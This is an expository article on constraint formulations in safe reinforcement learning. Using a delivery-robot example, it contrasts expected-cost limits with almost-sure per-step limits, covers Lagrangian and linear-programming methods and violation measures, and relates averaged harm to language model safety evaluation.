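# Expected-cost constraints and per-step hard limits in safe reinforcement learning, and the same averaging problem in language model safety scores

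## What is being limited: total or per-step cost, on average or with certainty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, observes what follows and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Engineers have used it for games, robots, data centre cooling and fine-tuning language models. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number for harm and looks for behaviour that earns as much as possible while keeping harm within a limit. That limit can be defined in several ways, and a system that stays within it under one definition can far exceed it under another.

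As an example, a delivery robot carries parcels along a route of 100 steps. At every step, the robot is in some *state* (its position, its speed and what its sensors detect nearby) and takes an *action*, such as turning or braking. One run along the route is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. A policy may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. *Reward* measures progress on the job, such as a point for each parcel that arrives on time. *Cost* measures harm and is never negative. Here, a cost of 1 means one dollar of damage to anything the robot touches. Apart from measuring cost in dollars, this is the usual setup, as described in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024).

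The same policy can produce episodes with low cost and episodes with high cost, because the policy may randomise and a car may or may not be in the way on the street. Defining a cost limit therefore requires choosing which feature of this distribution to restrict.

### The two limits in symbols

Let cₜ be the cost at step t. The *expected-cost constraint* is

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀] ≤ d

The constraint requires that the total cost of an episode, averaged over all the ways the episode can go, be at most the budget d. A sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and this kind of constraint is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The CMDP is the standard model of the field, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits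 it to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. Part of its appeal is that it sums and averages cost in the same way as reward, which lets researchers apply duality and linear programming.

Many papers also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, damage at the end of the robot's route would count about 37% as much as the same damage at the start. The examples here do not use discounting.

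The *per-step hard limit* is

P[cₜ ≤ w] = 1 for every step t

A per-step hard limit requires the cost at every step to stay at or below the threshold w with probability one, or *almost surely*. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. Letting go early even once breaks the limit, however many other releases are safe. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate a limit on the total cost with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The car can use a lot of energy on one stretch of road as long as the total stays within the battery's capacity.

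### Four constraints, three policies

The expected-cost constraint sums cost over time and averages it over chance, while the hard limit does neither. A designer can also sum without averaging or average without summing, which gives four constraints in all. All four are among the seven formulations from the literature that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

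Suppose the robot has a total budget of 1 and a per-step limit of 5, and consider three policies.

- Policy A costs 0.01 at every step, a cent's worth of wear on the kerb.
- Policy B costs nothing in 999 episodes of 1,000. In the remaining one it hits a parked car at the crossing, always the same step of the route, and that step costs 1,000.
- Policy C scrapes along a wall the whole way and costs 4 at every step.

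| Constraint | Condition | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[c₁ + … + c₁₀₀] ≤ 1 | passes (1) | passes (1) | fails (400) |
| Almost-sure total | P[c₁ + … + c₁₀₀ ≤ 1] = 1 | passes (always 1) | fails (1,000 in one episode of 1,000) | fails (always 400) |
| Expected per step | E[cₜ] ≤ 5 at every step | passes (0.01) | passes (1 at the crossing, 0 elsewhere) | passes (4) |
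| Almost-sure per step | P[cₜ ≤ 5] = 1 at every step | passes (always 0.01) | fails (1,000 at the crossing) | passes (always 4) |

Policy B satisfies both averaged constraints and violates both almost-sure ones. Its one bad episode has a cost of a thousand times the budget, but averaged over a thousand episodes this is exactly 1, the same as policy A, so an expected-cost constraint does not distinguish the two. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a milder example, in which the budget is 25 and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. The mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

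Policy C never has a cost above 4 on any step, so it satisfies the per-step limit, but its total cost is 400 on every trip. Only a limit on the total would catch this. C is not random, so requiring the per-step limit to hold with certainty instead of on average would make no difference.

Whatever the numbers, a limit that holds almost surely also holds on average. A per-step limit also implies a limit on the total, equal to the threshold times the number of steps. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes this second relation for averaged costs and adds that the reverse does not hold. For the robot, the implied limit on the total is 500, which is too loose to enforce a budget of 1. Lowering the per-step limit to 0.01 would keep the total within budget, but it would also rule out a policy that uses its whole budget on one unavoidable bump.

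Conversely, because costs are never negative, an almost-sure limit of 1 on the total also keeps the cost of each step at or below 1. This makes the almost-sure total limit the strictest of the four with these numbers. It would no longer be the strictest with a budget of 1,000, because policy B would satisfy it and still break the per-step hard limit.

If the total budget and the per-step limit are both zero, the four constraints are equivalent, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero almost surely at every step. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard constraints, argues that an expected-cost constraint with a positive budget has the wrong target when any non-zero cost means catastrophic failure. This problem comes from combining an average with a positive budget. Requiring an expected cost of exactly zero would be enough in principle, though getting a learning system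 to reach it is a separate problem.

### Keeping a running account

A limit on the total can be rewritten as a limit on each step that changes with the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that an episode stays within its budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining before that step. If the robot has a one-dollar budget and has done 40 cents of damage, its limit for the next step is 60 cents. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses another form of this equivalence, in which the total stays within budget almost surely if and only if the remaining budget never falls below zero.

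The rewriting requires the policy to know how much cost it has already incurred. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that policies that look only at the current state are not enough when a limit on total cost must hold almost surely. In their counterexample, going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it has to count how many times it has gone left. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this, and *Saute RL* (2022) takes the same approach.

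Castellano and colleagues then put the same problem under an average limit. A policy without memory can now do as well as any other by going left with a fixed probability, which is 5/6 for an average limit of five units. Its damage varies widely between episodes. One episode in six ends with none, a third end with more than five units, and about one in forty reaches 20 or more. The counting policy does exactly five units of damage in every episode. Both policies meet the average limit and earn the same average reward, so training a policy under that limit doesn't favor the steadier one.

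### What the average is taken over

The "expected per step" row is the easiest to misread, because authors use similar names for different limits. In the survey by Zhao, He and colleagues, a "state-wise" constraint is a hard limit on every step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, which has several of the same authors, formally defines the constraint as a limit on the expected cost of each step. Its algorithm limits something stricter, the expected highest cost in an episode. Policy B meets even this stricter limit, because its highest cost is 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand and zero otherwise, an average of 1.

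Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit a narrower average, the mean cost of the action taken in the state the system has actually reached. Low-cost steps elsewhere cannot offset an excess at one step. Whether policy B passes depends on whether the state reveals the danger. If the crossing looks the same every time and driving across goes wrong once in a thousand attempts, the mean cost of that action is 1, and B passes. If instead the sensors show a car in the way once in a thousand episodes and the robot drives on regardless, the mean cost of driving on in that state is 1,000, and B fails.

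Some constraints fall between limiting the average cost and limiting cost with certainty. For example, chance constraints cap the probability of exceeding a threshold, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraints cap the average cost over a specified fraction of the worst outcomes. Wachi and colleagues judge that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety but less reward than constraints on the average, and that the choice should depend on the application.

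### Safety during training and safety afterwards

All four constraints describe a single policy, but training produces a long sequence of policies, and the early ones are often bad. Zhao, He and colleagues separate *safety after convergence*, where only the finished policy has to satisfy the constraint, from *safety during training*, where every earlier policy has to satisfy it too. If the robot learns in a simulator or from records of past trips, its early mistakes damage nothing, and safety after convergence may be enough. If it learns on the street, it can damage parked cars from the first day, so safety during training matters too.

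Castellano and colleagues warn that methods built on expected cost typically guarantee a satisfactory policy only asymptotically, with no bound on how many violations occur before that. In Wachi and colleagues' survey, algorithms that limit total cost usually aim for safety after convergence, while those with almost-sure per-step limits typically aim for safety during training as well. This is only a tendency in the literature, because *when* a constraint must hold is a separate question from *what* it limits.

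In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that guarantees safety throughout learning, by which they mean that every policy the system executes has an expected total cost within the budget. They say explicitly that this doesn't guarantee that each single run stays within it. A robot that followed policy B for 10,000 training episodes would meet their definition throughout, and would hit about ten cars. The guarantee also holds only with a certain probability. If that probability is 99%, there is a 99% chance that every policy in the training run meets the average constraint, which doesn't mean that 99% of episodes stay within budget.

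Zuo and colleagues take an intermediate approach, allowing violations while the system explores but bounding the total excess over the limit. This total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as much training brings about twice as much total excess. Violations become less frequent as training continues, but someone still bears the consequences of the early ones.

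The same question applies to language models, with prompts in place of episodes. A language model is a policy that maps prompts to responses, and Wachi and colleagues list fine-tuning such models to be helpful without being harmful as a use of safe reinforcement learning. Harm averaged over all prompts can stay within its budget even when a handful of responses cause nearly all of it, as with policy B at its crossing.

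## The case for limiting expected total cost

Wachi and colleagues count a limit on expected total cost among the most popular constraints in safe reinforcement learning, even though it allows Policy B to hit a parked car once in a thousand trips. One reason is that engineers can compute the best policy under such a limit with existing methods. Defenders also argue that the limit bounds the probability of a disaster if the designer chooses the cost and the budget well.

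### Why the problem is a linear programme

For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the robot takes action a in state s. Together these numbers form the policy's *occupation measure*, and they determine both averages:

expected total reward = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

expected total cost = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

Here r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the mean reward and mean cost of taking action a in state s, and the sums run over all states and actions. Both totals are linear in x, so if the robot drives over the crossing twice as often, that action contributes twice as much to each.

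The robot can't set these numbers freely, because it has to arrive in a state before it can act there. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. This balance is linear too. Finding the x with the highest reward, subject to the balance and to a total cost of at most d, is therefore a *linear programme*, which standard software solves efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are moderate. Dividing x(s, a) by the total number of visits to s then gives π(a | s), the policy itself.

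*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications* (Zadorojniy, 2004) restates the main theorems of Altman's 1999 book for problems with finitely many states and actions. If some policy can meet the constraints, the linear programme has a solution, and the policy read off from it is optimal. Some optimal policy also uses no more randomisations than there are constraints, so a robot with one constraint needs to choose at random in at most one state.

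Suppose the robot can take a short route through a car park, with a reward of 10 and expected damage of $3, or a long route, with a reward of 6 and expected damage of $0.50. If the budget for expected damage is $1 per trip, the best policy takes the short route on one trip in five. Its expected damage is 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × $0.50 = $1, and its expected reward is 6.8. A robot that had to take the same route on every trip could get a reward of only 6 within the budget.

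This simplification loses information, because an occupation measure records how often each action occurs but not which actions occur in the same episode. An average can be computed without that information, but a limit on every single episode can't be enforced without it. This is why the almost-sure limit on the total required adding the remaining budget to the state.

### Replacing the budget with a price

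A robot with a camera has far too many states to list, and its designer rarely knows the transition probabilities. The *Lagrangian method* avoids both difficulties. It charges the robot a price λ for each unit of cost and trains it by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (expected total cost − d))

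where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high final price as a sign that the system gives up a lot of reward to reduce that cost.

In the example with two routes, the right price is 1.6. The short route is then worth 10 − 1.6 × 3 = 5.2 and the long one 6 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 5.2. Adding back the price of the allowed budget, 1.6 × 1, gives 6.8, which matches the result of the linear programme. A price of 1 gives 8, and a price of 2 gives 7. Every price yields an upper bound on the reward that a policy can earn within budget. The difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best achievable reward is the *duality gap*, which is zero in this example.

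*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). This isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and optimisation problems without this kind of structure often have a gap. The proof uses the fact that averaging the occupation measures of two policies gives the occupation measure of a third, whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which is enough to make the duality gap zero. Altman had earlier shown that there is no gap for problems with a countable number of states, under his own set of conditions.

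Slater's condition excludes a budget of zero, because costs are never negative and so no policy can have an expected cost below zero. The 2019 theorem therefore does not cover the one budget at which an average limit and a hard limit coincide.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can be any rule, but in practice it is a neural network. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the error with which the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. They acknowledge that commonly used networks may not be flexible enough, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. The method also needs a good solution to the ordinary learning problem at each penalty weight. In a small test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved each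 step exactly. It shrank more slowly when they took a single approximate learning step per change in the penalty weight, though the agent still learned to use the safe bridge.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that learning under an expected-cost constraint is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the prices. This is a little too strong. At a price of exactly 1.6, the two routes score equally, so an ordinary learning algorithm may return a policy that crosses the car park every day and does three times the permitted damage. The usual remedy is to mix policies from different rounds of training. The gap can also reopen if the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and wants a guarantee for the worst case in a range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained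 Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which this happens, and in which the gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single known value.

### Staying near the budget during training

With an adjustable penalty, the policy may spend much of its training over the cost limit, because the penalty rises only after the cost has. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every intermediate policy to meet the limit as well. Their algorithm, CPO, was the first general-purpose method to offer a guarantee of this kind for neural networks. At each update, it searches only policies close to the current one, estimates their expected costs from recent episodes, and chooses the one with the most reward among those that appear to be within the limit. Two policies are close if the KL divergence between them, an average measure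 of the difference in their action probabilities, is at most δ.

The estimate can be wrong, because a new policy visits different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error:

expected discounted cost of the next policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, which is too loose to be much use as a certificate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis to another constraint, has the same factor of (1 − γ)⁻² and notes that neither bound accounts for errors in estimating costs from samples. Even a perfect bound of this type would apply only to expected cost, so policy B would pass.

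The working version of CPO simplifies the update further and can overshoot the cost limit, in which case the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. The paper also adds a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In its simulations, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while a method that adjusted the penalty weight on cost during training often over- or undercorrected. The paper also tested fixed weights on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. With a weight of 1, the robot largely ignored the safety cost, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. These results are good evidence for setting a cost limit and letting an algorithm find the weight.

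Later work gives firmer guarantees for smaller problems. The first algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. By design, it overestimates the cost of anything it has little data on, and it runs the known policy until it has enough data to try others. With high probability, every policy it runs has an expected cost within budget. If no such starting policy is known, a second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a constant, however long training lasts. That total can hide early violations because costs below budget in some episodes offset costs above it in others.

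### Costs that really do average out

For some costs, only the total matters. If a robot uses a little more electricity than planned on one trip and a little less on the next, its owner pays the same bill. The same is true of wear on tyres and motors. Suppose wear averages one dollar per trip, with a standard deviation of two dollars. Over 10,000 independent trips, the total averages 10,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 200 dollars. Requiring every trip to cost at most one dollar would severely restrict the robot without saving the owner much money.

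Many of the early applications were in communications networks. Altman's book, according to its publisher Routledge, considers a controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Zadorojniy studies a transmitter that must send data with as little delay as possible while keeping its average power below a limit. The transmitter also has a limit on peak power, which the designer enforces by leaving higher power levels off the list of available actions. One linear programme can therefore include both an average constraint and a hard limit when the hard limit depends only on the action.

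The same reasoning can defend policy B. A company that runs a million trips under policy B should expect repair bills of about a million dollars, with a standard deviation of about 3%. If only money is at stake and the company can pay, this is a predictable expense, no worse than policy A's wear on the kerb. Someone who thinks policy B is clearly worse presumably believes hitting a car does harm beyond the repair bill. On this view, the fault lies in the cost function, which omits that harm.

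### What an average limit proves about rare events

An average limit also says something about single episodes. An episode with a total cost of at least k contributes at least k times its probability to the average, and no other episode contributes less than zero. So

P(total cost ≥ k) ≤ d / k

*Markov's inequality* implies that, with a budget of 1, at most one episode in ten can cost 10 or more, and at most one in a thousand can cost 1,000 or more. Policy B meets the last bound exactly, so no better bound is possible from the average alone.

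If one accident in a thousand trips is too many, the designer can change the cost to 1 for every unsafe step and 0 for every other step, without discounting. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is then no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. This is the *union bound*, and it follows from Markov's inequality with k = 1. A budget of 0.0001 therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step in an episode at or below 0.0001. If "unsafe" means more than five dollars of damage, policy B has an expected cost of 0.001 and exceeds the budget by a factor of ten. The designer can also keep the original dollar budget, since a second constraint adds only one line to the linear programme.

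Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, express the same certificate as a share of steps. If 99.9999% of steps are safe on average, a 100-step episode is safe throughout with probability at least 0.9999. They also show that discounting weakens the guarantee, which then holds only up to a chosen time and requires a smaller budget the later that time is. With γ = 0.99, covering 1,000 steps requires a budget about 23,000 times smaller than without discounting.

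Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a CMDP can tolerate violations in every episode as long as their total stays under the budget. This is correct if the budget allows one or more unsafe steps per episode. With a budget of 0.0001, at most one episode in 10,000 can contain a violation, so the objection is to the size of the budget.

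Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tight budget is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so it can rule out good policies. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a flower bed once in 10,000 trips and stays there for 50 steps. Its probability of an unsafe episode is 0.0001, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.005, which is 50 times the budget of 0.0001. To meet the budget, it could get stuck only once in 500,000 trips. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward lost by using the tight budget is at most about δ times the Lagrange multiplier on the averaged constraint, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The multiplier may rise as δ falls.

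Defenders can avoid this loss by assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and 0 to every other step. The state then has to record whether an unsafe step has already happened, but the expected cost is exactly the probability of an unsafe episode. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a similar cost, which is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. A chance constraint on the whole episode thus becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint, which the same linear programme and Lagrangian method can handle. Many complaints about averages are actually about a particular choice of cost or budget.

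### What the reply depends on

The certificate requires costs that are never negative. If a policy has a cost of 1,000 in half its episodes and −1,000 in the other half, its average cost is zero and Markov's inequality does not apply. The optimisation still works in this case. *Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2013) develops the linear-programming approach without requiring costs to be non-negative or even bounded below. A designer who gives the robot credit for careful driving can therefore lose the certificate because the credit offsets other costs, and the solution will not show that this has happened.

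The cost must also measure the harm that people care about. If the robot's contact sensor misses nine collisions in ten, a recorded rate of 0.0001 per episode means a true rate of 0.001. Even with perfect sensors, a cost of 1 for every unsafe step gives a dented bumper and a broken leg the same weight. Weighting by severity distinguishes them, but then someone has to choose a weight for the broken leg, and the certificate is again d / k.

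An expectation also depends on where episodes start. Zadorojniy points out that a policy optimal from one starting state may break the constraint from another. Suppose that 99% of trips start at a depot where the robot never has an accident, and 1% start at a depot where it has an accident on one trip in every hundred. The overall probability of an accident per trip is 0.0001, which is within budget. If the company later splits its trips equally between the depots, the probability rises to 0.005, although the robot behaves as before.

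Finally, the policy must be tested against its budget. If the budget allows one unsafe episode in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test episodes without a failure. Learning such a policy can be even harder. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2026) study limits on the long-run average cost per step. They show that meeting a limit exactly, rather than within a small permitted error, multiplies the number of samples needed in the worst case by roughly 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy beats the limit. If the limit is one unsafe step in 10,000 on average, ζ cannot exceed 0.0001, so 1/ζ² is at least 100 million.

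Budgets in dollars are harder to check. A thousand test trips under policy B have a 37% chance of including no accident, and the measured average would then be zero. If the damage from one trip has no upper limit, no number of harmless trips is enough to verify the average.

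## How an average can conceal rare severe failures

A policy can stay within an average cost limit and still cause severe harm. The best-known reason is that the harm is rare, but with some choices of cost, severe harm can occur in every episode without the average exceeding the limit. These two problems need different remedies.

### Rare events

The budget that allows policy B a $1,000 accident once in a thousand trips would also allow $1 million of damage once in a million trips. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stricter limit, under which the running total of cost must never exceed the budget. A policy optimal under an expected-cost constraint can exceed this limit by any amount.

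The usual defence of an average limit is Markov's inequality, under which an accident's permitted frequency falls in proportion to its damage. This proportion is right for someone who thinks a $1,000 accident is exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 scrape, and someone who thinks it is worse can assign it a higher cost. If the cost of a step is the square of its damage in dollars, policy A has an average cost of 0.01 per trip and policy B has an average cost of 1,000, so an average limit now separates them easily. But squaring makes the average depend even more on events that few tests will include.

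### Credits that offset damage

Suppose the cost function rewards careful driving by assigning −0.1 to each careful step and 9 to a collision. A trip with 99 careful steps and one collision has a total cost of 99 × (−0.1) + 9 = −0.9, so the robot can collide on every trip and still meet a budget of zero.

Some negative costs are legitimate. When an electric car recovers energy by braking downhill, that energy replaces some of what the car used on the way up. Careful driving after a collision shouldn't count as a negative cost, because it doesn't repair the damage. Wachi and colleagues forbid all negative costs in their survey, which rules out both cases, and say that their theoretical results depend on this restriction.

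Some cancellation remains even when negative costs are forbidden, because unused budget on some steps offsets excess cost on others. Suppose the budget is 10 for 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. If 99 steps have zero cost and one has a cost of 9.1, each of the 99 is 0.1 below its share and the other is 9 above, which again sums to −0.9. The unused budget can never exceed the total budget, whereas a robot with negative costs can keep adding to its offset for as long as it drives.

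Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, also remove this credit. Their *step-wise violation* is the sum of max(c(s) − w, 0) over every step of every training episode, where c(s) is the cost of the state the system is actually in and w is the threshold. Steps at or below the threshold count as zero, so they can't offset steps above it. With w = 0.1, the trip above has a violation of 9.

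Their algorithm estimates which states are unsafe and which actions could lead to them, then looks for reward among the remaining actions. The total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The total can't be zero, because a system that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has to discover the unsafe states.

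### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for about 0.7% of its full value, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. On a longer route, a robot could do about $150 of damage at step 500 of every trip and still stay within a discounted budget of $1. The robot also benefits from delaying a risky manoeuvre, because a delay of 69 steps halves the discounted cost.

Discounting can be interpreted as accounting for the chance that an episode ends early. If an episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the weight on step 500 is roughly the probability that the episode lasts that long, and the discounted total is an ordinary expected total. This interpretation is wrong for a robot that nearly always finishes its route, and the designer can stop discounting the cost.

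The standard formulation in Wachi and colleagues' survey allows different discount factors for reward and cost. However, the Lagrangian method is simplest when the two factors are equal, because the algorithm can then treat r − λc as a single reward. Designers therefore have a reason to discount damage even when late damage is as bad as early damage.

### Easy starts and dangerous starts

The expected cost also averages over starting states, as in the earlier example of a robot that leaves from two depots. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example in which this averaging changes which actions are allowed. A system starts in a left or a right state, and only its first action counts. From the left state it can stay, with a cost and reward of 0, or move right, with a cost and reward of 1. From the right state it can only stay, with a cost of −1 and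 a reward of 1. The average cost must not exceed zero.

If every episode starts on the left, the system is never allowed to move right. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, it is allowed to move right in a third of those that start on the left, and if half start on the right, it is allowed to do so every time. Moving right is just as harmful in each case, but a larger share of easy starts offsets more of that harm in the average. Adding 1 to every cost and to the budget gives the same answers, so the result doesn't depend on having a negative cost.

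Averaging can also hide a high expected cost partway through an episode. Suppose a robot reaches a fork and takes an empty street, at zero cost, on nine trips out of ten and passes a school on the tenth. With an expected-cost budget of 1 per trip, the robot may have an expected cost of 10 each time it passes the school, because the average over all trips is still 1. If the same budget applied at the school, the expected cost there could be at most 1.

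This conflicts with *Bellman's principle of optimality*, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the system has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that an expected constraint can make the only optimal policy violate this principle, and that constraints on each run don't have this drawback.

The designer can set a separate budget for each starting state and solve a separate linear programme for it, so that the depot with no accidents no longer offsets the other. This works only for differences that the designer knows about and that the state records. With a language model, the prompt is the starting state, and nobody can list all the dangerous prompts in advance.

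### Cautious episodes and reckless ones

Averaging can also take place over the training process. Let Jₖ be the expected total cost of the policy that the system uses in episode k. Researchers add up the excess over the budget in two ways:

weak violation = Σ (Jₖ − d)

strong violation = Σ max(Jₖ − d, 0)

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) set out this distinction in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Under weak violation, an episode with expected cost below the limit can offset one above it, while strong violation counts only the amounts over the limit. Some papers, such as *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), call these "cancel" and "hard" violation. The name "hard" can mislead, because this measure still uses each episode's expected cost, so a policy with zero hard violation can still break a per-step hard limit.

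The Lagrangian method can produce this kind of offsetting. In the two-route example, suppose the algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier after every trip and then picks the better route. When the multiplier is below 1.6, the algorithm picks the short route, which exceeds the budget by $2 and pushes the multiplier up. It then picks the long route for four trips, each $0.50 under budget, which brings the multiplier back down.

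The penalty weight therefore never converges, and the robot takes the short route on every fifth trip. Over 1,000 trips, 200 exceed the budget by a total of 400, and the other 800 are under it by a total of 400. The weak violation is 0 because it lets the trips under budget offset those over it, while the strong violation is 400 because it counts only the excess.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) tested a standard Lagrangian algorithm on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The algorithm oscillated and went on violating the constraint indefinitely, even as its average error shrank. Increasing the learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller.

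Regularisation did make the policy settle down. It adds a bonus for keeping the policy random and a term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight on the constraint, towards zero. Müller and colleagues prove that their algorithm's strong violation grows no faster than K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. This guarantee is weak, since ten times as many episodes can bring 8.5 times as much violation, but the algorithm did better in the simulations.

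*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that improves on this considerably. It combines regularisation with a safety margin. The algorithm starts with a target for expected cost well below the budget and relaxes this target as it learns more. The margin shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is about a tenth of its original size.

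A margin that covers the total error is enough to control weak violation. To control strong violation, the margin must shrink slowly enough to cover the error in each later episode separately. Strong violation then grows only by logarithmic factors as the number of episodes, T, increases. In exchange, the reward lost during learning grows as T^(5/6), so running ten times as many episodes multiplies the loss by about 6.8, compared with 3.2 at the best possible rate.

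In tests on random problems with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two rival algorithms oscillated. Zuo and colleagues had scaled the margin down by a factor of 100,000 because the margin in the proof was too cautious to be practical. The tests therefore support the algorithm's design more than its guarantee. The constant in the guarantee may also be large, since the proof allows the maximum possible violation in every episode of an initial period.

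*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses weak violation, adding up the signed differences and taking the positive part only at the end. This is reasonable if training takes place in a simulator, where early violations harm nobody. A bound on weak violation then certifies a policy picked at random from all the training rounds, though not necessarily the last one.

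There is a clear case for using the strong measure on a real street, but the measure has limits. Müller and colleagues point out that a system in an unknown environment can't be safe in every episode without further assumptions, because it can't identify an unsafe action before trying it. Jₖ is also itself an average, so policy B has a strong violation of zero no matter how many cars it hits.

### One long violation or many short ones

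A total cost doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so eight unsafe steps in a row have the same total cost as eight scattered along the path. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long violation is usually worse than scattered ones. They illustrate this with two paths near a forbidden zone that have similar total costs, but the longest run of unsafe steps is eight on one path and three on the other.

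Their metric, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), divides the longest such run in each episode by the episode's length. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these values over a stage of training. In their experiments, they averaged only the worst tenth of batches.

EMCC can reverse a ranking of algorithms based on their average violation rate. In one task, a point moves towards the centre of a circular forbidden zone in episodes of at most 50 steps. SAC-LB was in violation for 11% of its training steps and TRPO-Lag for 21%, so SAC-LB looks safer on average. But in the last third of training, SAC-LB had the worse EMCC, at 0.57 compared with 0.18 for TRPO-Lag.

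TRPO-Lag's low EMCC does not show that it was the safer algorithm. Eckel and colleagues report that it moved straight through the zone. Its final policy had an average cost of 9, above the limit of 5, while SAC-LB's had a cost of zero. An EMCC of 0.18 corresponds to 9 consecutive steps out of 50, so TRPO-Lag scored well because it crossed the zone quickly. These results are averages over only three training runs, but they show why EMCC should supplement the total cost instead of replacing it.

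A designer can also build duration into the cost by assigning 1 to the first unsafe step in a run, 2 to the second, and so on. A run of eight unsafe steps then costs 36, while eight unsafe steps split into runs of three, three and two cost 15 in total. The state has to record the length of the current run, much as it recorded the remaining budget earlier. Whether long runs should cost more depends on the harm, since eight separate collisions may well be worse than one long scrape.

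### Why optimisation makes this worse

A policy chosen without regard to the constraint might have rare severe failures by chance. An optimiser maximises reward per unit of expected cost, so it will produce such failures whenever allowing them earns reward at the lowest expected cost.

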